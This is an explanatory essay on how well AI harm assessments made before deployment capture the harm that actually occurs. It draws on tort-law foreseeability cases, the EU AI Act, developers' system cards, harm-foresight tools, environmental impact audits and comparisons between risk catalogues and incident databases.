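# Do harm assessments made before deployment capture most of the harm AI systems cause?

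## What it means for an assessment to capture realised harm

Before an AI system goes into use, somebody usually tries to work out what harm it could do. The developer runs tests, the organisation that will use the system may describe who it could harm, and in some places a regulator requires both. A harm assessment is a document or process that lists, tests for or estimates a system's harms before deployment. Deployment means making the system available for real use, whether to the public, to customers or to staff inside the company that built it. The question is how much of the harm that occurs after deployment was included in the assessment.

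Suppose a company releases a general-purpose chatbot after an assessment that names three harms: wrong medical advice, help with fraud, and leaks of personal data. A year later all three have happened, but in quite different amounts from what the company expected. Some users have also come to rely on the chatbot so heavily that they have dropped their friends, a harm the assessment did not list. Whether the assessment succeeded depends on whether it was meant to name likely harms, name every harm, or predict how much of each would occur.

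Harm assessment before deployment relies mostly on four kinds of document. A system card is a developer's report on a new AI system, published with it, that describes the tests the developer ran and their results. A model card is a shorter sheet on one trained model, listing its intended uses and known weaknesses. An impact assessment usually comes from the organisation that plans to use a system, such as a hospital or a police force, and sets out whom the system could affect and how. A risk taxonomy is a general catalogue of kinds of harm, from which the writers of the other three documents take their headings. There are now so many taxonomies that researchers review them in bulk. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) cites one review that drew on 172 papers and other resources.

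### Three questions about one list

Realised harm is the harm that a system's use actually causes, whether or not anyone records it. Foreseen harm, F, is realised harm of a kind the assessment names, and unforeseen harm, U, is the rest. Three questions follow, which people often confuse.

- Coverage is the share of realised harm that was foreseen, F / (F + U).
- Predictive accuracy is how closely the harm that an assessment predicts tracks realised harm, across systems or across kinds of failure.
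- Decision reliability is the probability that the option that looks best on foreseen consequences is best on all consequences.

Suppose the chatbot company had to choose between a version that forgets each conversation and one that remembers them. Both bring the same benefits, and all harm can be measured in one unit, say thousands of euros, which is a large simplification.

| Kind of harm | Forgets: predicted | Forgets: realised | Remembers: predicted | Remembers: realised |
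|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong medical advice | 20 | 60 | 10 | 45 |
| Help with fraud | 60 | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Leaks of personal data | 10 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Emotional dependence (not named) | none | 10 | none | 30 |
| Total | 90 | 100 | 85 | 110 |

For the version that forgets, coverage is 90%, but predictive accuracy is poor. Medical harm was three times the prediction, and fraud was a third of it. The totals don't show this because the two errors cancel, but a company that had spent its safety budget in line with the predictions would have guarded mainly against fraud, when medical harm turned out to be larger.

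The assessment also leads the company to choose the more harmful version. The company predicts less harm from the version that remembers than from the other, 85 against 90. Even if it had predicted every named harm perfectly, the figures would be 80 against 90, and the version that remembers would still look better. But that version does more harm in total, 110 against 100, because memory increases the one harm that nobody named.

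Low coverage doesn't necessarily lead to a bad decision, either. If emotional dependence had added 50 to the harm under both versions, coverage would have dropped to 62% for the version that remembers and 64% for the other. Choosing the version that remembers would have been right, because its total harm would have been 130, compared with 140 for the other. The effect of unforeseen harm on the choice depends on how much that harm differs between the options (the mathematics behind this comes later). Decision reliability is a probability over many such choices, so we can learn little about it from one good or bad choice.

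### How finely to describe a harm

The 90% depends on how the company worded its list. If the list had included "harm to users' wellbeing", it would have covered emotional dependence, and coverage would be 100%. If it had said "phishing emails" instead of "fraud", and the fraudsters had used the chatbot to write romance scams, F would fall to 70 and coverage to 70%. The harm itself is the same in each case. Changing the wording can produce almost any figure, because an entry as broad as "misuse" covers nearly every future misuse, while one as narrow as "this scam on this platform in this month" covers nearly none.

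Lawyers have long faced this problem of description. David Owen, a scholar of tort law (the law under which one person must pay another for harm), collects examples in *Figuring Foreseeability* (2009), and quotes the complaint of the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré that "in one sense everything is foreseeable, in another sense nothing". Courts have disagreed, for example, about whether the maker of a petrol can without a childproof cap could foresee that children would play with it. A Wisconsin court held in 1979 that such play was foreseeable, since curious children might taste the petrol or pour it out in a game of "gas station". A Maryland court held in 1987 that it was not, given a label that warned against keeping the can in living areas. Two Michigan rulings, three years apart, also disagreed about whether the owner of a vacant building should expect criminals to use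 it.

Coverage also depends on whose predictions are counted. A hospital that deploys a diagnostic tool may have listed five harms, the tool's developer fifteen, and researchers several hundred. An accident the hospital did not foresee can therefore already be familiar to researchers. Coverage will nearly always look high when measured against the whole field's predictions, because someone has described almost every harm.

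That kind of foresight protects people only if it reaches those who build and deploy the system, and there is some evidence that it often doesn't. Do, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *That's important, but*, interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American research universities, nine of whom had put a system into public use. The interviewees thought it important to consider side effects on society but generally didn't do so. They had no formal method for it, and academic careers reward fast publication. The interviewers chose participants for variety, so the study can't show how common this is, and company safety teams may behave differently. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an assessor knew about a harm just because someone could have foreseen it.

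Readers can therefore interpret a coverage figure only if they know which kinds of harm it was based on, who wrote that list, and when they finalised it. The date matters because it is very easy to find a category that fits an accident after it has happened.

### The kind of harm and the manner of it

Courts have to settle this question to decide who pays. Under the English and Scottish law of negligence, the kind of harm must have been foreseeable, but not its extent or the exact way it happened.

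The leading case is the Privy Council's *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), known as *The Wagon Mound* after the ship involved. Furnace oil carelessly spilled from the ship spread across a harbour to a wharf. Molten metal from the wharf set fire to cotton floating on the oil, and the wharf burned. The trial judge found that the defendant could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. The oil had also gummed up the wharf's slipways, which was minor but undoubted damage, and under an older rule a careless person who had caused some damage was liable for all the direct consequences of the carelessness. The Privy Council rejected that rule. Liability now required damage "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen", and fire was not of that kind. The Privy Council also wrote, "After the event even a fool is wise", a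 caution that applies to anyone who matches accidents to risk lists.

The House of Lords decided *Hughes v Lord Advocate* two years later, in 1963. Post Office workmen in Edinburgh had left an open manhole unattended under a tent, with lit paraffin lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, took a lamp inside to play. It fell down the hole, the paraffin vaporised and exploded, and the eight-year-old was severely burned. The experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion, and the Scottish courts had rejected his claim for that reason. The House of Lords allowed it because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though these burns happened in an unexpected way and were worse than anyone would have predicted. Lord Jenkins thought the distinction between burning and explosion "too fine to warrant acceptance".

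Nine months after Hughes, the Court of Appeal answered the same question the opposite way in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963). That makes it harder to carry over to AI a rule of describing harms at the level of "burns" and ignoring the route. In Doughty, an asbestos-cement lid slid into a bath of molten cyanide at 800 degrees. Nobody worried, and two men leaned over to look. A minute or two later the bath erupted and injured the claimant, because the heat made the lid give off water, which turned to steam. Factories had used such lids for over 20 years without anyone suspecting this could happen. The claimant's lawyer argued that a splash of hot liquid was foreseeable, that a splash would have burned him too, and that the eruption was only a bigger splash. The court rejected this argument, and Lord Justice Harman called the damage "of an entirely different kind". Lord Pearce,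 who had sided with the burned boy in Hughes, was one of the judges who ruled against the burned worker.

One can reconcile the two, because the lamp was a known source of danger that behaved oddly, while the lid was a source of danger that nobody knew of. But "kind" then has to cover the hazard as well as the injury, since both injuries were burns. Writers of AI risk lists also choose between classifying by injury and classifying by hazard, often without noticing it. "Financial loss" is an injury, while "a hidden instruction in a web page takes over the agent" is a hazard. A list of injuries will nearly always have higher coverage than a list of hazards, but it gives engineers much less to work on.

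"Foreseeable" also doesn't mean "likely". In *Jolley v Sutton London Borough Council*, decided by the House of Lords in 2000, a council had left a rotting boat on a housing estate for two years. A 14-year-old boy jacked it up to repair it, and it fell on him and left him paraplegic. Litigation Letter's *Children's Mischief is Foreseeable* records that the trial judge found the council liable and the Court of Appeal overruled him. The Lords held the council liable for an injury that was foreseeable though not particularly likely. *The Wagon Mound* was supposed to make the law simpler, but a journal note on the Court of Appeal's ruling, *Remoteness of damage in negligence*, concludes that this hope "failed dismally", which seems fair. The law gives a usable default, that the kind of harm must be foreseeable but its manner and extent need not be, but no formula for deciding what counts as a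 kind.

The legal test also differs from coverage in that it concerns what a reasonable person should have foreseen rather than what the assessor wrote down. A company that assesses nothing has zero coverage, but a court could still find that every harm its system caused was foreseeable.

### "Reasonably foreseeable" in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act uses the legal phrase "reasonably foreseeable" in setting a duty to anticipate harm. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a redline by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the EU's July 2026 amendments did not change the passages discussed here. Article 3 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the system's intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction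 with other systems, including other AI systems. This definition is partly circular because it uses "reasonably foreseeable" to explain the same phrase. It establishes that people or other systems might cause the misuse, but not how much of it the provider (broadly, the developer) should have been able to foresee.

Article 9 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring or border control. Their providers must do four things throughout the system's life:

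- identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended;
- estimate the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse;
- evaluate other risks that show up in data from monitoring after release;
- adopt measures against the risks they have identified.

Providers must also test before release, against metrics and thresholds that they set in advance. But Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. A foreseeable harm falls outside the duty if the provider cannot reasonably reduce it in these ways, so even a fully compliant assessment can have coverage well below 100%. These duties are not yet in force. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that they start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses and on 2 August 2028 for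 AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

The same amendment illustrates the problem of description, with lawmakers as the assessors. The 2024 Act defined deep fakes but did not explicitly ban systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds that ban, citing developments since 2024 and the spread of "nudification" apps. The lawmakers of 2024 did foresee this harm under the heading "deep fakes", but under the heading they now use, the Act's list of bans had a gap. The new ban also covers systems not built to make such images if the images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Adding "reproducible" is useful because an outside tester can check whether an outcome is reproducible,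 while nobody can check foreseeability alone.

### What can become of a harm

Coverage sorts realised harm into two bins, and for most purposes two are too few. A finer sorting asks what the assessor did about each harm as well as whether it was on the list:

1. Foreseen and prevented. The company tested whether its chatbot would give instructions for making a poison, found that it would, and fixed it.
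2. Foreseen and measured, but still realised. The company measured how often the chatbot gave wrong medical advice, judged the rate acceptable, and people came to harm anyway.
3. Foreseen but never measured. The assessment mentions fraud in a paragraph, and nobody ran a test for it.
4. Not foreseen. Emotional dependence appears nowhere.

F consists of harms that were foreseen and realised, whether or not they were measured, and U consists of realised harms that were not foreseen. Prevented harm is in neither because it never happened, so preventing foreseen harm lowers coverage. Suppose the company had stopped all the wrong medical advice from the version that forgets. Total harm would drop from 100 to 40, but coverage would also drop, from 90% to 75%, because F would now be 30 out of 40. A developer who prevents everything on the list has coverage of zero. Low coverage can therefore result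 from a bad list or from very good safeguards, and the fuller classification is needed to tell which.

The classification also distinguishes unintended harms from unanticipated ones. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote in 1936 about "unanticipated consequences", meaning outcomes that nobody foresaw. Most researchers now write "unintended consequences", but Do and colleagues point out that an unanticipated consequence is always unintended, while people often anticipate a consequence they do not intend. The company did not intend the wrong medical advice, for example, but it had measured how often such advice occurred. Do and colleagues cite Parvin and Pollock's worry that the looser term lets people disown results they could easily have foreseen. Here, "unintended" covers every realised harm in the classification except deliberate ones, and "unanticipated" covers only unforeseen harms.

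Harms also go unforeseen for different reasons. *The "Merton Classification" in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* gives Merton's list of causes, which includes ignorance, as with the asbestos lid, and immediate interests, where people want the intended result so much that they never look at other effects. More research would cure ignorance but do little for a team that is racing to a launch date.

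### Why nobody has the denominator

The invented table has a column for realised harm, which no real study has. Paeth and colleagues help to edit the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that in 2024 held over 750 incidents, backed by more than 3,000 reports. An incident is an event in which somebody alleges that an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Their account of what is hard to record explains why no one can simply add up the harm.

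Some harm has no clear start or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against families. It is unclear when the faulty component came into use, and just as hard to say when the harm ended for children whom the authorities had placed in foster care. The editors also have to decide whether to count the scandal as one incident or as one for every family. Other harm happens too often to log. A chatbot with millions of users and a small rate of false statements can mislead thousands of people in much the same way, and hardly any of those cases will be recorded. Some harm, such as that from a recommendation system that spreads misinformation, may be visible only across a population, with no single person able to report it.

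So every coverage figure is an estimate from partial records, and the gaps can make it too high or too low. In the example of the version that forgets, true coverage is 90%. Suppose people report half of the bad advice, fraud and leaks, but only a tenth of the emotional dependence, because few of them see it as something a chatbot did. The records then hold 45 units of foreseen harm and 1 of unforeseen, and coverage appears to be 98%. Now suppose instead that journalists focus on new kinds of harm, and the press reports all of the dependence but only a tenth of everything else. The records then hold 9 units of foreseen harm and 10 of unforeseen, and coverage appears to be 47%. A researcher with only the records cannot tell which of these has happened.

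## How harm assessments are made and where harms are lost

Nobody can add up the harm that actually occurs, but following an assessment from start to finish can show where harms are left out. Assessors usually set a scope, list hazards, choose which to test, run the tests, compare the results with a threshold, add safeguards and sign off. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a large language model, is a useful example because it comes from a leading developer and at least one outside critic has examined it closely.

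### Scope and hazards

Anthropic ran part of its tests on Opus 4.8 under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks. These tests covered chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and development, and high-stakes misalignment (roughly, a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend, with serious consequences). The company also tests for more everyday problems. Its *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, lists evaluations of user wellbeing, honesty, and safety when the model carries out tasks by itself. A developer using that list might well have noticed the emotional dependence that the invented chatbot company missed.

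All of these tests examine the model, but much also depends on what other people build around it. Suppose a hospital connects the model to its appointment system and tells receptionists to follow the model's ranking of urgent cases. If they stop checking the ranking, patients could be harmed by an arrangement that did not exist when Anthropic ran its tests. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, analysed reports from the AI Incident Database and warned that model-centred approaches could especially neglect harms from integration and from failures of human oversight, both of which are present in the hospital example.

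Even the wording of the scope affects which harms people think of. Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *AHA!*, asked paid online workers and a language model to complete short stories about AI systems that go wrong. In pilot runs, some stories did not say how people would use the system's output, and the answers described problematic uses of the system. The researchers wanted consequences instead, so they specified the use. In one example, a system that detects toxic language in an email notifies the employee's manager. This suited their purpose, but an assessor who specifies the intended use this precisely will probably hear less about misuse.

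Assessors build the list of hazards from taxonomies, past incidents, expert workshops and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Taxonomies and incident records contain only what has already been described, so they become outdated as products change. In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) collected thousands of AI products and found that autonomous agents made up 1% of those from May 2023 to October 2024 and 18% of those they added for the following 20 months. A hazard list based on incidents from the first period would probably have included little about agents. Workshops can draw only on what the participants know, and red-teamers mostly find failures they can provoke within a session.

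People also tend to look for faults. *Farsight* (2024) reports a study of 42 people, recruited at Google, who build prototypes with language models. When asked to imagine harms without help, most began with ways the system could fail, such as a wrong summary or badly stored data. This leaves out harms that occur when a system works as intended, as when students use a good summariser to cheat on homework. Similarly, a user can become emotionally dependent on a system whose every reply is kind and accurate, because the harm comes from what months of such replies do to the user's other relationships.

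Harms from interactions between systems are easy to miss because each developer tests its own product. Twenty systems from different companies make 190 pairs, and usually nobody is responsible for testing them together. If two companies' purchasing agents negotiate with each other, they could settle into behaviour that neither company saw when its agent dealt with humans. Tests also miss slow harms because they end too soon. A week-long test would not detect that a coding assistant weakens junior programmers' skills slightly every month.

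One remedy is to show the list of possible harms to the people the system will affect. The *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022), a proposal for assessing AI systems, includes a stage where these people add harms missing from the project team's list. They are likely to know how a benefits office treats its clients, which an engineer may not, but they are no better placed than the engineer to foresee a harm that takes ten years to appear.

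### Tests, thresholds and sign-off

Listed harms often go untested because they are hard to measure. A developer can score whether a model gives correct steps for growing a pathogen, but it is much harder to score whether the model leads a million people to see less of their friends. The developer may well spend the testing budget on the first harm and only describe the second in writing. Even a good test covers only a small sample of what users will ask, and it usually measures a stand-in for harm, since a dangerous answer injures nobody until someone acts on it. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021), in a summary of research on algorithmic impact assessments, relays the advice that the impacts assessors record should match actual harms as closely as possible.

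The next step is to compare the results with a threshold. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance capabilities beyond those of the company's most capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated two months later, uses similar reasoning. Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already judged to pose very low alignment risk, and its tests found no new alignment properties of concern.

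This way of reasoning saves a lot of work, but assessors are likely to miss again whatever they missed in the older model. It also leaves out how much people will use the new model. A cheaper model that causes half as much harm per conversation, but is used in ten times as many conversations, causes five times as much harm in total. A model behind the frontier is also not necessarily safer than the one its users had before. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk as very low, but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models.

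CSET objects to using capability as a guide to harm at all. It reports that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with model capabilities, since many recorded incidents involve single-purpose systems. This is a good argument against using capability to predict everyday harm, but it is much less convincing for biological weapons. Developers set capability thresholds for those weapons to prevent the first incident, so past incidents can't show whether the thresholds are set well.

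Developers can also move a threshold. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a blog review of the card, Zvi Mowshowitz objects to a change in how Anthropic describes the threat from new biological and chemical weapons. The old description concerned a model that could "significantly help threat actors", while the new one concerns a model that could stand in for scarce, world-leading specialists. Mowshowitz calls this a strictly harder threshold to cross, and complains that Anthropic presents the change as a clarification in the card but calls it a revision in the policy itself. A model that helps attackers substantially without replacing such specialists could have crossed the old threshold but would not cross the new one. Anthropic may still be right that a lack of top specialists is what holds attackers back.

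Developers then add safeguards, which can give one model several levels of risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model in two forms. Fable, the form for general use, has additional safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. An assessor therefore has to say which form the results apply to. Safeguards of this kind also don't prevent harms that nobody listed.

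After sign-off, the system keeps changing. The developer may add memory or new tools, and customers write their own instructions for it. Anthropic does revise its system cards, but the revisions listed in the changelogs for Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 mostly correct details in the document. Six days after the date on the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic corrected a statement about how much text the model could use in one evaluation. A later edition of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 corrects a benchmark score from 70.7% to 70.6%. It also corrects the wording of a commitment from "all future models" above a certain capability to "all future frontier models" above it, which changes the set of later models the commitment covers. Neither change to the Opus 4.6 card adds a harm that users had met in practice.

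### Why assessors miss harms

Merton attributes unanticipated consequences to ignorance, error, immediate interest, basic values and self-defeating prediction. All five can operate at any step of an assessment, but each does the most damage at a particular step. Interviews with researchers and developers contain examples of most of them.

Basic values cause harms to be missed when the team sets the scope of an assessment. Merton had in mind people who feel that their values require an action and so don't examine its other effects. One researcher told Do and colleagues that it made little sense to worry about the negative consequences of their own work, since it was designed to mitigate a problem. Someone who thinks this way has no reason to begin an assessment. More templates may not help either. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes an abundance of templates for responsible-AI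 (RAI) assessment, including one from Microsoft, yet it focuses on practitioners who don't champion such work.

Ignorance matters most when the team lists hazards. In interviews by Do and colleagues, 18 of the 20 researchers described unintended consequences that their own work had after testing or release. Ten said they did not spend enough time thinking about such consequences, and four said they spent none. One had put a demonstration online expecting few visitors, and the public sent it over a million inputs designed to make it fail. Many participants in the *Farsight* study said they had never before tried to imagine the harms of an AI feature. The most common difficulty they reported was imagining who would use the feature and for what.

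A team's immediate interests are strongest when it decides what to test, because each extra test delays the result everyone wants. Do and colleagues found that researchers considered consequences when a grant application, an ethics board or a conference required it. One interviewee added that grant applicants tend to present the impact of their work favourably to win the money. A participant in the *Farsight* study similarly said that developers have few incentives to look for harms. Neither study can show how common this is, because the first interviewed 20 academics and the second recruited 42 people at one company.

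One kind of error Merton describes is assuming that what worked before will work again. A company risks this error at the threshold step when it clears a new model because it resembles an old one. A related error is assuming that somebody else has checked. Several of the researchers relied on their university's ethics board to catch bad consequences, but US federal rules bar these boards from considering effects on society at large.

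Publishing a prediction or adding safeguards because of it can make the prediction defeat itself. In Merton's example, Marx's prediction that the masses would grow poorer encouraged workers to organise, which helped prevent it. Similarly, an AI developer who predicts a wave of phishing emails may block them, and the fraudsters may turn to romance scams. The forecast for phishing then looks too high and the one for romance scams too low, even if both were reasonable when made.

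### Tools for foreseeing more harms

Most proposed remedies address assessors' ignorance of possible harms by giving them a better form or software that suggests harms. There is little evidence on how well the forms work. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study, teams filled in one of three prominent forms for an imaginary video chatbot, which was either general-purpose or designed to interview job applicants. The study concluded that such forms could help people imagine and reduce harms, and noted that few researchers had evaluated them before.

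AHA!, a tool by Buçinca and colleagues, builds a grid of the people an AI system could affect and the ways it could go wrong. Each cell becomes a short story, such as one about a qualified job applicant whom the system rejects, and online workers or a language model describe the harm that could follow. The researchers tried the tool on five hypothetical systems, for hiring, lending, content moderation, workplace email and medical diagnosis, and collected 4,113 examples of harm. The 98 workers and the model, GPT-3, found similar numbers of distinct harms but different types, so using both gave a more varied list than either alone. Nine responsible-AI professionals who looked at the results found harms they thought they would have missed, but they also pointed out that users of the tool would have to read through a long list of harms instead of thinking them up.

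*Farsight* tested software of the same name, which uses a language model to suggest uses, affected people and harms while a developer writes instructions for an AI feature. The study compared Farsight and a simpler version, Farsight Lite, with a written guide that combined Microsoft's advice on harm modelling with a published taxonomy. Participants listed about four more harms on average with either version than with the guide, but some of these were the software's own suggestions, which they only had to accept. After using either version, participants also found more harms without help than in their first unaided attempt, which is better evidence of learning. The average increase was 2.4 harms after Farsight and 3.0 after Farsight Lite, while the guide produced no improvement.

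Seven raters, who did not know which tool had produced each harm, then scored the 989 harms for likelihood and severity. They found no significant difference between the tools, and the study concludes from this that the extra harms were as good as the others. That conclusion is hard to accept because the raters barely agreed with each other, and scores that noisy could easily hide a real difference. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. This also casts doubt on predictive accuracy, since the raters had experience in responsible AI and read the same descriptions, but could not agree on which harms were likely.

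Two later tools try to base their suggestions on past events. *RiskRAG* (2025) describes software that finds similar models, takes risks from their model cards and from the AI Incident Database, and ranks the risks partly by whether they have already caused an incident. The model cards are a weak source because 96% of those with a risk section had copied it from another card, so the researchers kept only the 2,672 unique ones. In user studies, first with 50 developers and then with 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals, they examined how people judged and used the reports.

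Tang and colleagues came closest to a test over time. Their software, RiskLens, recommends past incidents that a new product's designers should know about. They trained it on products and incidents up to October 2024, then tested it on 150 products from the next 20 months. Its top recommendation beat that of a simple text search in 85% of cases. But the judge was GPT-4o, the language model that had also supplied the training ratings, and it judged only how relevant an incident was to the product. Nobody checked whether the product later had a similar incident. In a separate study, 21 users rated their own risk assessments higher after using RiskLens, but there was no control group, so some of them might have improved their assessments simply by going over them again.

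These studies give decent evidence that software can make a list of harms longer and more varied. They don't show whether the additional entries would have covered more realised harm. AHA! couldn't have shown this, because its five systems were hypothetical. To test it properly, researchers would need to list harms for real products with and without the tool, freeze both sets of lists on release day, and compare them a few years later with the harm that occurred.

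### How environmental assessors scored their forecasts

AI impact assessments are partly inspired by environmental planning. Developers of mines, dams and roads have long had to predict a project's effects before building it, and in some cases researchers later checked what had happened.

*Auditing the precision and accuracy of environmental impact predictions in Australia* (Buckley, 1991) describes the first nationwide audit of such predictions. Buckley discarded the many vague statements and scored only predictions that were quantified, critical and scientifically testable. Their average accuracy was 44%, with a standard error of 5 points. This figure measures how close the predictions came, not the share that were right. Accuracy was 33% where the impact was worse than predicted and 53% where it was as predicted or milder. Buckley reports this difference as statistically significant, but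 the 20-point gap has a standard error of about 11, so it is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

A British audit reported much more favourable results, but it used a looser standard than Buckley's numerical score and covered only 488 of the 865 predictions selected. In *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000) used site visits, interviews and documents to check predictions from 28 projects. They judged 79% of the predictions they could audit to be accurate or nearly so. These made up 44% of all 865 predictions, and the true share could be anywhere from 44% to 88%, depending on the ones they could not check.

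Vagueness is a large part of the problem. EIANZ's *dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, a note from the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, says that statements about impacts are often ambiguous and impossible to verify, and that reports tend to conceal their uncertainty. AI assessments have the same weakness. In five years, an auditor could rerun a benchmark from the Opus 5 card, but the card's claim of "very low alignment risk" has no number attached, and it would be hard to show that the claim was wrong unless a disaster had happened.

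EIANZ says that assessors rarely miss an impact altogether but often over-predict or under-predict impacts. If so, environmental assessments have high coverage but poor predictive accuracy. But EIANZ bases this on a handful of studies, and an audit that starts from the list of predictions, as these two did, is not designed to find an impact that nobody predicted. AI assessors also have a harder job, because people find new uses for a general-purpose model every week, whereas a mine stays in one place and does much the same thing for decades.

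Such audits remain unusual. Ahammed (2007), in *The Role of Monitoring and Auditing in Environmental Impact Assessment (EIA) Process*, ranks monitoring and auditing among the weakest parts of environmental assessment worldwide. Auditors have checked even less often whether the promised benefits arrived. Collard, Dempsey and colleagues (2023), in *Years late and millions short*, checked this for coal mines in British Columbia and found that the benefits came late and fell short of what was promised. Officials often approve a project because they expect its economic benefits to outweigh damage such as harm to an endangered species. If the benefits then fall short, the approval may have been a mistake even if the assessors foresaw every harm.

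## Foreseen risks compared with recorded incidents

Environmental auditors could check a finished project against its assessors' predictions. The nearest equivalent for AI is to compare lists of foreseen risks with records of what has gone wrong. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks developers describe for their own models, the risks researchers describe for AI in general, and the harms journalists report.

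The risks that developers described came from Hugging Face, a website where companies and individuals share AI models. In July 2024 it held 461,181 model cards, of which 64,116 had a section on risks, limitations, misuse or something similar. On 52,983 of these, the developer had left the template's request for risk details unanswered, and others only pointed to another card. The remaining 9,668 cards, about 2% of all the cards, mention risks a total of 37,401 times.

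Rao and colleagues took their list of foreseen risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of 967 risks from 43 published frameworks. For harms that had happened, they used the AI Incident Database, which by January 2025 held 869 incidents based on 4,406 media reports.

Rao and colleagues then compared all three sources using the repository's seven categories. Human coders had already sorted the repository's risks. GPT-4o classified each developer mention and each incident three times, and the researchers kept a category only if it came up at least twice. GPT-4o agreed with human coders on 84% of a sample of 50 developer risks and, in a separate test, on 83% of the repository's risks. Rao and colleagues report no comparison with human coders for the incidents.

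| Category | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | about 40%, together with the next row | 27% |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 37% | see above | 24% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
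| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The 40% is what remains of the researchers' total after subtracting the other five categories.

Bias and technical failure make up 81% of developers' mentions but 51% of incidents. Developers rarely mentioned malicious use. Most incidents in that category are fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, which account for 15% of all incidents. Researchers spread their attention more widely, and socioeconomic and environmental harm made up more than four times as large a share of their mentions as of incidents.

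Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers tend to overlook malicious use and misinformation. That is fair for developers on malicious use, but it seems too strong for researchers, since malicious use made up 17% of the risks they listed. Part of the remaining gap may come from the sorting. Humans sorted the researchers' risks and GPT-4o sorted the incidents, so the two columns are not strictly comparable. In the test on the repository, GPT-4o put 32 risks under malicious use and 26 under misinformation that human coders had put elsewhere. If the test covered all 967 risks, such errors would inflate each share by about three points, before subtracting any mistakes in the other direction. Rao and colleagues reply that many of these cases aren't errors, because the categories overlap. Even if they are, a few points of error can't explain the difference between 4% and 22%.

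### How closely the emphasis matches

Adding up the smaller of the two shares in each category measures how closely two distributions match, from 0% for no overlap to 100% for identical distributions. For developers and incidents, the sum is 27 + 24 + 4 + 10 + 3 + 1.4 + 0.6, or 70%, where 1.4 is the share left for socioeconomic and environmental harm after subtracting the other six categories from 100%. For researchers and incidents, the overlap is 77% if the researchers' joint 40% splits fairly evenly, and at least 61% however it splits. These sums are calculated from the shares in the table, and Rao and colleagues do not report them.

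An overlap of 70% is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who knew nothing about AI would also score 70% by giving each of the seven categories an equal share.

The comparison is also a weak test of foresight because many developers could have read about the incidents before they wrote their cards. Most of the 869 incidents were already in the database when Paeth and colleagues described it in 2024, around the time of the Hugging Face snapshot.

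Incidents from 2025 are a better test because they were recorded after the snapshot. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to sort the same database into the same seven categories. In an earlier edition, malicious actors accounted for 57% of the incidents reported in 2025. That category received only 4% of developers' mentions, so even if the other categories matched perfectly, the overlap could be at most 47% (4% + 43%). For researchers, the maximum is 60%. These figures are rough because the tracker uses a different classifier from Rao and colleagues, but they suggest that developers' emphasis became a worse guide to incidents within about a year.

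Rao and colleagues compared the 2024 cards with a snapshot from 2022 and found that the share of mentions about malicious use had quadrupled, to the 4% in the table. Over the same period, the proportion of cards with any risk section fell from 17% to 14%. Rao and colleagues suspect this is because many newer models are adapted from older ones, and developers reuse the older models' risk sections.

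### Why this is not a measure of coverage

The overlap shows whether people wrote most about the kinds of harm that were most often reported, while coverage is the share of incidents whose harm was on the list at all. GPT-4o had to put every incident into one of seven categories, and both developers and researchers had already named risks in all seven, so coverage at the category level had to be 100%.

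When descriptions are narrower, whether they cover an incident becomes a matter of judgement, as it did for the courts. One entry in the developers' catalogue, for a model that makes video from text, is "outputs realistic faces". In one incident in the database, scammers used deepfake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada. The entry arguably covers the scam, but Rao and colleagues consider it too vague to help anyone prevent one.

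The shares do not measure predictive accuracy. A researcher who lists ten kinds of economic harm and one kind of fraud is not forecasting ten times as much economic harm as fraud. Rao and colleagues counted all 37,401 mentions by developers, including duplicates. If a hundred developers copied the same risk section from a popular model, each risk in it was counted a hundred times, even though only one person had thought about it.

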